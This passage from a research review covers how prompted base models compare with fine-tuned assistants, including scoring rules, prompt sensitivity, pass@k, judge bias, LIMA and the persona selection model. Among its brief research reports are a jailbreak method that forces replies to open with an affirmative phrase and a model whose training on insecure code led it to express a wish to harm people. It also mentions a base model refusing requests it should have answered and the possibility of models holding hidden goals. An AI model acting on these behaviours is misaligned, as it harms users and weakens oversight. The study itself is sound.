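Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training text can still test the model on an altered version of a common task, for which the usual answer is wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine, which is carried, and four left over.

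Addition follows the same procedure in base 9 as in base 10, so a model that has learned it in general should manage both, while one that has mostly memorised the answers to particular sums should do well only in base 10. To check that the models understood the changed rule, the team also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows a given number in base 9.

The table shows GPT-4's scores as percentages, with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and no demonstrations.

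| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Recalling a note of a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
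| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 interpreted most of the changed rules correctly but often failed to apply them. On the chess task, it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also tended to do worse on the changed versions.

Models seem to do better on common variants of a task than on rarer ones that are closer to the usual version. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. On guitar chords, the altered tuning it handled best was drop D, a popular alternative. These results suggest that the models' skill comes partly from practice on particular versions of a task.

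Part of the drop may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, and base 11 has an extra digit. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse under time pressure and could adapt if they had long enough.

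Demonstrations closed much of the gap. With sixteen worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. The low zero-shot scores therefore did not mean that GPT-4 could not do the task. But the gains were levelling off by sixteen demonstrations, and Wu and colleagues doubted that more would close the remaining gap. They concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist, since models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too.

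None of the four models was a base model. The team tried some openly available models but left them out because they followed instructions so poorly that a program often could not find an answer in their output. The scores also come from early 2023 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested newer models, including o4-mini and QwQ-32B, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Unlike the tasks of Wu and colleagues, its tasks require a model to work out the value of a hidden variable in a program and then determine what would have happened under different conditions. The reasoning models were almost always right when given the hidden value, but scored less than 50% when they had to infer it. Because the difficulty is the extra step of inference rather than an unfamiliar rule, the result does not show whether newer models still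 struggle with base 9.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

The opposite approach is to keep the task unchanged and train a model on text that cannot contain it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a base model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

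For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on text from today's web. That text includes computer code, while Talkie's training text should include none because it predates digital computers.

The researchers tested whether talkie could nevertheless learn to program from its prompt. They used HumanEval, the test of completing Python functions that Anthropic also used in 2021. The experiment worked as follows:

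1. The team trained pairs of models of increasing scale, one of each pair on old text and the other on web text.
2. They put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as demonstrations.
3. They added the unfinished function that the model had to complete.
4. They gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct solution was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

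In the most impressive example, the prompt included a cipher function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions.

The scoring method makes this hard to judge. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model that copies a function from the prompt with occasional small changes could sometimes make the right change by luck. Ruling this out would require knowing how often talkie changed the plus sign and how often it changed something else. The skill may also have been familiar even though the format was new, since ciphers that shift letters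 are many centuries older than talkie's training text.

This experiment is few-shot, because the prompt demonstrates Python. But the pre-training text should contain no Python, so programming is unseen in the strictest sense. Brown and colleagues could not be sure that the task of removing inserted characters was absent from GPT-3's training text.

Talkie's training text also includes some modern material, because some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The team built a filter to remove this material, but Levine and colleagues report that talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion weights learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. If any code leaked in the same way, it would have improved talkie's programming results. Leaks therefore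 cannot explain why talkie did so badly, but they leave some doubt about its few successes.

The missing code probably explains only part of the gap. Software transcribed the old text from scanned pages and made many errors. In controlled experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also scored lower than its twin on standard tests of knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of that gap. But the two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so a general weakness is unlikely to account for all of talkie's difficulty with Python.

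A larger version would show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026, the team was training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. It also estimated that it could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. No larger version appears to have come out yet. *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well language models represent the past, still tested the version with 13 billion weights.

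Talkie also has a chat version, but its conversations are not evidence of what prompting the base model can do. The team fine-tuned the base model on instructions and responses extracted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained it to produce responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. This training introduced modern habits, such as the numbered-list style of web articles, which the smaller version used afterwards.

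The base version would be good for testing assistant prompts. Its training text should contain no chatbot transcripts or modern instruction data, so if the HHH prompt made it helpful and led it to refuse dangerous requests, it could not have learned this behaviour from earlier AI assistants. Levine and colleagues do not report such a test.

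## How far do scores depend on wording, sampling and scoring?

Anyone testing talkie with an assistant prompt would have to decide how to format the questions, how many answers to sample and how to score them. Each of these decisions can change a score by tens of percentage points. A zero-shot score therefore depends on the prompt format, sampling method and scoring rule as well as the model.

### Three scoring rules

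Many tests of base models offer a fixed set of answers, and a program uses the model's probabilities to choose one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) compared several rules for choosing. In the three rules below, q is the question, a is an answer and n is the number of tokens in the answer.

- Raw probability chooses the answer with the highest P(a|q). This is a product of one probability per token, so it tends to favour short answers.
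- Length-normalised probability chooses the highest (1/n) log P(a|q), the average log probability per token.
- The mutual-information score chooses the highest log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The program estimates P(a) by placing the answer after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:".

Suppose that a weak model has to name the country whose capital is Ouagadougou, and gives these invented probabilities:

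| Answer | Tokens | Probability after the question | Average per token | Probability after the neutral phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| United States of America | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Burkina Faso | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 50 |

Scoring by raw probability ranks France first, a common one-token answer. Length normalisation ranks the United States of America first, because "States of America" is easy to predict after "United" and raises the average probability per token (the fourth root of 0.0016 is 0.2). The mutual-information score ranks Burkina Faso, the right answer, first because its probability, though low, is 50 times higher with the question than without it.

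Holtzman and colleagues argue that scoring answers by raw probability underestimates base models because different wordings of the same answer split the probability. Asked what a person could use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the options include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", the right option gets little probability, and "puddle" may score higher.

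No rule was best on every test. These are zero-shot scores for the largest GPT-3, in percentages:

| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

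On OpenBookQA, the scoring rule mattered more than model size. GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 42.8% using mutual information, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 33.2% using raw probability.

A control in the same study suggests why the best scoring rule varies. When GPT-3 chose the answer with the highest probability without the question, P(a), it scored 10.6% on OpenBookQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The right answers there tend to be unusual phrases, and dividing by P(a) corrects for that. On HellaSwag the same control scored 43.5%, so the right endings are often the more natural text even without the context, and dividing by P(a) removes that information.

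Brown and colleagues usually scored GPT-3's answer options by length-normalised probability, but they used a form of mutual information for three datasets, including OpenBookQA. GPT-3's HellaSwag score of 78.9% would probably have been about 20 points lower if they had used raw probability.

Askell and colleagues used mutual information to score their comparisons of helpful, honest and harmless replies because the two replies often differed greatly in length, and they report that this choice made a significant difference. It matters especially for honesty and refusals, since models often give high probability to generic answers such as "I don't know". Raw probability could reward a model for choosing such an answer even if it would choose the same one for any question. On TruthfulQA, the scoring rule greatly changed the scores but not the trend with model size, so the trend is the safer finding.

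### Spaces, capitals and synonyms

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, changing the layout altered accuracy much more than adding the HHH prompt did. Askell and colleagues tried three versions. The official one is in lower case, with spaces before punctuation marks and "didn't" split into "did n't". The second is a tidied version from OpenAI, and the third presents each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

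The researchers suggested that this could itself count as an alignment failure, and they found that the HHH prompt did not narrow the gap between versions. A helpful person would overlook the stray spaces, but they affect a text predictor's output because they are evidence about what kind of document it is continuing.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much prompt formatting affects accuracy on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. They kept the instruction, demonstrations and questions the same, and varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each task they tried ten formats and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. Testing more formats would probably have shown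 larger gaps.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

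Most of the models in that study were base models, but the prompts contained one or five demonstrations. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) instead varied the wording of the instruction, mostly without demonstrations, on 16 instruction-tuned models. They generated about 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks and checked them by hand. On one task, a version of T0 ranked first of eleven models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger one's by 46%.

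Mizrahi and colleagues recommend reporting either the best or the average score over many paraphrases, depending on the purpose. On one set of simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 with their best instructions but did worse on average. For prompted base models, the score with the best prompt is the one to use when testing whether any prompt can turn the model into a good assistant, but the average and worst scores across wordings are needed to judge whether that assistant will cope with users who all phrase things differently.

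### Are newer models less sensitive?

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates demonstrations. Across 30 separators, MMLU scores for three small instruction-tuned models varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@", its best separator, and 33.0% with a question mark. Its average was 69.3%, only about nine points below its best score, so the wide range depends on the worst separators. Naming the separator in the prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 14 points.

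Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models with twelve prompt templates. When answers were scored by probability, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma-2's written replies with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

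When a program that recognised equivalent expressions scored a mathematics test, rankings were about as consistent as with the model judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than earlier studies implied.

An average score can stay steady across templates while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. When people marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 graduate-level science questions, only 26 of the questions (52%) got the same verdict with all twelve templates. On the other 24, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others, so a person who asked one of these questions once could get a wrong answer because of the template.

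*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included larger commercial models and altered the questions without changing the right answer. The table shows how many points each model lost with the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests with no demonstrations in the prompt. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Typos and altered words or spacing | Extra characters before or after the prompt | Paraphrases |
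|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases did the least harm to three of the four models. Askell and colleagues likewise found that rewording their questions rarely confused large models. However, GPT-4o wrote the *Brittlebench* paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier. Typos, which real users make, lowered every model's score by at least six points. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

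Evidence on whether base models are more sensitive to wording than fine-tuned ones is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how particular combinations of words in a question affect the probability of the right answer in 50 open models, before and after a trivial change to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". These effects were less stable in base models than in fine-tuned ones, and in zero-shot prompts than in few-shot ones. A base model with a zero-shot prompt would then be the least stable combination. But the effects often changed even when the model's answer did not, so the measure is not a direct guide to accuracy.

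By contrast, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive to the prompt than their base models, on a measure based on outputs. This happened for Llama-3-8B with every training dataset tested. The review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, one of the fine-tuned chat models that URIAL narrowly beat in 2023.

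Results also conflict on whether larger models are steadier. Su and colleagues found a 70-billion-parameter Llama model no steadier than an 8-billion-parameter one. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) found larger Qwen3 models much steadier across ten paraphrases, but only on one task, ranking search results.

### One success in many tries

A score also depends on how many answers the model may give. Under pass@k, as in talkie's Python test, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

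Increasing k, the number of tries per problem, can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 3% of the time, and a fine-tuned model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try, the base model averages 3% and the fine-tuned model 45%. With 128 tries, the base model averages 98%, because 1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 0.98, while the fine-tuned model reaches only 50%.

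Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct final answers. They gave the base and trained models the same zero-shot prompt, leaving out demonstrations because these might have affected the base models' reasoning.

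The trained models were better on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 tries. Without demonstrations, base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but some of their samples were well formed and correct, so a test that allows only one try would miss this ability.

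Less varied output explains only part of the trained models' disadvantage. When the team raised the trained models' sampling temperature until their output was as varied as the base models', they did slightly better over many tries but still fell behind the base models. The MT-Bench comparisons showed that a base model's first replies also depend heavily on such settings.

A model given many tries may also guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one answer had correct reasoning for 24 of them. On a harder competition test, the same was true for five out of six problems, not counting one unclear case.

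Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, questioned whether base models reason so well. They counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this standard, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. A small language model checked the reasoning, and the team confirmed by hand that its checks were reliable. The two studies are partly compatible, because a base model can reason correctly once on a problem and still reach most of its right answers by faulty reasoning.

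Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 tries, is nearly the same for a problem that a model solves one time in eight as for one it always solves, since 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is almost exactly 1. Further training on such problems cannot raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to fail on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, their model's average score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

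Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found some that the trained model could solve but the base model had failed 256 times. More problems went from solved to unsolved, so the average hid these gains. However, 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row (0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77), so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

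*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer case, in which a base model that handles both images and text never solved mazes of five or more steps in up to 512 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model had some success on mazes where it had consistently failed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how this can happen without any new skill. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in about a thousand tries. Raising the success rate for each step to 90% raises overall success to 35%.

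Success in many tries is a limited measure of an assistant. A programmer can run 100 candidate functions and keep the one that passes the tests, but a person asking for medical advice can't tell which of 100 replies is right. Extra tries also help an attacker who makes harmful requests. First-try scores therefore matter most for helpfulness, while a safety test should also count the worst of many replies.

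### How a model judge can reward style and length

Open-ended replies have no single correct answer, so many studies of prompted base models use another language model to grade them. The judge models in *Flaw or Artifact?* agreed closely with people, but their task was easy because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. A model that grades an essay or advice for depth and clarity has no correct answer to compare it with, so it has to rely more on features that usually accompany quality, such as length, headings and a confident tone.

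Even a moderate preference for length can produce a misleading win. Suppose that two models write equally good replies, that a judge chooses the longer of two equally good replies 70% of the time, and that the first model's reply is longer in 80% of the pairs. The first model then wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of comparisons, with no advantage in quality. A prompt can create this difference in length by itself. A base model that copies the style of URIAL's demonstrations, for example, is likely to write longer replies than one without a prompt. Some of the measured benefit could then come from the judge's taste. More comparisons would make the 62% more precise but no less misleading.

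Researchers can reduce length bias by comparing replies of similar length, or by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it, as the corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0 does. Correcting for style is harder, partly because a clear layout does help the reader. Judges may also favour text written by language models, which Romanou and colleagues mention as a possible reason models cope so well with GPT-4o's paraphrases. This bias could favour a base model whose demonstrations come from a model related to the judge.

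The wording of the judge model's prompt can also vary between studies. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 judge prompts, which differ in details such as whether the judge is told "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge", and relates these details to how well different judge models agree.

### What broad test suites leave out

BIG-bench and HELM, two large collections of tests for language models, were meant to give a wider view than any single test. The BIG-bench tasks that Mizrahi and colleagues used range from identifying languages to solving logic puzzles and answering questions about a table of penguins. But according to Mizrahi and colleagues, both collections test every model with a single instruction template per task, so neither varies how a task is worded.

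Fixed questions with short answers work well for testing base models, because a program can present each question as text to complete and score the possible answers by probability. They work less well for testing an assistant. Test items with a prepared opening supply the earlier replies, but in a long conversation the model has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. Prompted base models did worst in conversations that required this, and were far behind fine-tuned models by the second reply on MT-Bench.

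Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how well a model can use tools, which requires it to issue a command in an exact format, read the result and decide what to do next. For example, a multiple-choice history question would not have revealed prompted Gopher's empty offer to look up Prague Castle.

A fixed list of questions also cannot replace testing with an adversarial user. The HHH prompt improved results on Anthropic's prepared comparisons, but did not noticeably help against its red team.

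## What does fine-tuning add that the base model lacks?

Fine-tuned models handled follow-up questions and hostile users better than prompted base models did. Fine-tuning may have added knowledge and skills that the base model lacked, or it may only have made existing abilities more reliable. If the difference is mostly reliability, a better prompt could close much of the gap. The reliability explanation fits the evidence on style and simple instructions well, but the evidence on reasoning less well.

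### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If so, fine-tuning should need only a small number of examples.

To test this, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The requests varied widely, but the responses consistently had the tone of a helpful assistant.

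People judged the resulting model, also called LIMA, on 300 test prompts. They found its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

LIMA also handled unfamiliar requests. Zhou and colleagues gave it 20 requests, including one for stand-up comedy, that were unlike anything in its training examples. They rated 45% of its responses excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50. With only 20 requests, the difference in failure rates amounts to fewer than two responses.

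The results on safety were weaker. Thirteen training examples showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

LIMA was fine-tuned on a thousand examples, which cannot contain everything it knew about travel, cooking and history, so most of that knowledge must have come from pre-training. But the experiment doesn't rule out that further fine-tuning would have added something, especially as people preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's.

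### Which words does fine-tuning change?

Before building URIAL, Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the predictions of base and chat models token by token:

1. Llama-2-7B-chat answered a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the chat model's answer up to that point.
3. They recorded where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

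Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's weight and length.

The researchers called a token shifted if the base model ranked it below third. In three pairs of models, including one based on Mistral, they found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, slightly less than the 7.8% implied by the averages above. Many of these tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a polite reply, "Here" before a list, and "Remember" at the start of a closing reminder. Others, such as "sorry" and "cannot", belonged to refusals. The predictions of the two models in each pair differed most at the start of an answer and became more alike as it went on.

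Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

### A few tokens can decide an answer

In this test, the base model continued text by the chat model at every position and never wrote a whole answer itself. The chat model had already opened politely and chosen a structure. A partial answer by a good assistant is a strong prompt, so the test measures how well the base model can continue an assistant's answer, not how well it can act as an assistant on its own.

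This may also explain why the differences faded, though they persisted in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, which used answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

Whole answers can also differ greatly even when the base and chat models agree on most single tokens. If 5% to 7% of tokens are shifted, a 200-token answer contains 10 to 14 shifted tokens. With 77.7% agreement, the base model's first choice would differ from the chat model's token at about 45 of the 200 positions. If matches were independent, the base model would have only an 8% chance of matching the first ten tokens in a row (0.777¹⁰ ≈ 0.08).

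These tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", are few and common, but a single one can determine the content of the rest of the reply. A refusal and instructions for a crime may differ at the first word. Marks and colleagues point out that many attacks on chat models work by getting a reply to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because the most consistent way to continue is then to help.

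Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a related point about chess programs in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which of its moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much such tokens matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with each of two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using methods called SimpleRL and DAPO. One model wrote most of each solution, and the other chose the token at positions where their predictions differed strongly. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

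| Model writing most of the solution | Tokens changed by the other model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.9%, from SimpleRL | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | 5.0%, from the base model | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | 7.8%, from DAPO | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | 10.1%, from the base model | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Replacing about 38 tokens per solution with SimpleRL's choices gave the base model all of SimpleRL's advantage, and replacing 29 tokens per solution in SimpleRL's output with the base model's choices removed it. The base model's choices mostly looked reasonable, but they made the solutions go wrong.

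The same experiment also supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Where the models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. But the base model could not identify the positions where a token other than its first choice was better, and the experiment used the trained model to choose both the positions and the tokens.

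These small numbers are specific to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the same base model on worked solutions changed its predictions at many more positions.

### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model follow instructions even if the training data contains none. They trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. They also trained copies on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem to a given title. A judge model then compared each fine-tuned model's answers to varied requests with those of the same base model trained on the full LIMA data. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

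| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained only on responses had no examples of how a response relates to a request, yet they performed nearly as well as the models trained on both requests and responses. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which could have taught the models this relation, but removing these restatements made almost no difference.

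The base models seem to have already learned which responses fit which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues gave them an instruction with two good responses, one written for it and one for another instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. A base model may therefore rank the matching response above the other but rank both below other text, such as a further request. Training on responses makes responses in general more probable. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that in prompts, demonstrations containing only answers worked almost as well as complete ones.

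The models trained on one task, such as writing poems or recipes, are more surprising because they still gave ordinary answers to other requests. A model trained on word problems explained how US states got their names. The exceptions were the chess-trained models, which almost always responded with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

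The team then tried to get the same effect with no training at all. They adjusted the probabilities of Llama-2-7B with three handwritten rules:

- The end of the answer becomes more probable as the answer grows longer.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less probable by a fixed amount throughout.
- Any token that has already appeared becomes less probable.

These rules raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Leaving out any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The fifteen tokens include "I", "We" and "should", which the base model had used to refuse requests it should have answered.

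The rules contain no information about recipes, history or even what an instruction is, so the ability to respond must have come from the base model. But the win rate was only 24%, and the opponent was a small model trained on about a thousand examples. The test also measured answer quality, not safety. Instruction data in pre-training is less of a concern than usual, because OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any and the results for the two models were similar.

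### The persona selection model

A training example may have such wide effects because it changes which character the model imitates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic call this idea the persona selection model. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many personas, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that response, much like a demonstration in a prompt.

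Some of the evidence comes from how fine-tuned models generalise. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same, but writing it on request suggests an obedient character rather than a malicious one.

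In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Researchers can also study the effects of fine-tuning by breaking a model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a concept. Features found in a base model mostly keep their meaning after fine-tuning. In GPT-4o, one feature that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters also controls much of the misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. This training apparently drew on a type of character already represented in the model rather than creating malice from scratch.

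Later studies of other models support this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pre-training and can still be used to change the finished chat model's behaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions can be read as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of instruction-tuned models.

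### How complete is the persona account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. The possibilities they describe range from a model that only simulates characters, so that any goals belong to the Assistant, to one that has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In between, fine-tuning might add a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single persona has that aim.

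Researchers may overestimate how much fine-tuning reuses existing features, because features carried over from pre-training may be easier to recognise than new ones. Some features appear only in fine-tuned models. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, and many relate to refusals or to the model's responses to false information.

One experiment is hard to explain if fine-tuning only selects a character for the assistant's lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue a user's message that offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip.

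When predicting the user's words, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed Claude's predictions even where the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they also consider it possible that the model itself has acquired preferences.

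Claude also changed the subject when asked to continue a plain document that began with instructions for producing anthrax. An assistant prompt sets up a dialogue, so it would not obviously protect against misuse that involves no dialogue.

Marks and colleagues expect the account to become less accurate if developers greatly increase fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without imitating human games. But Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up this training.

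### The assistant axis

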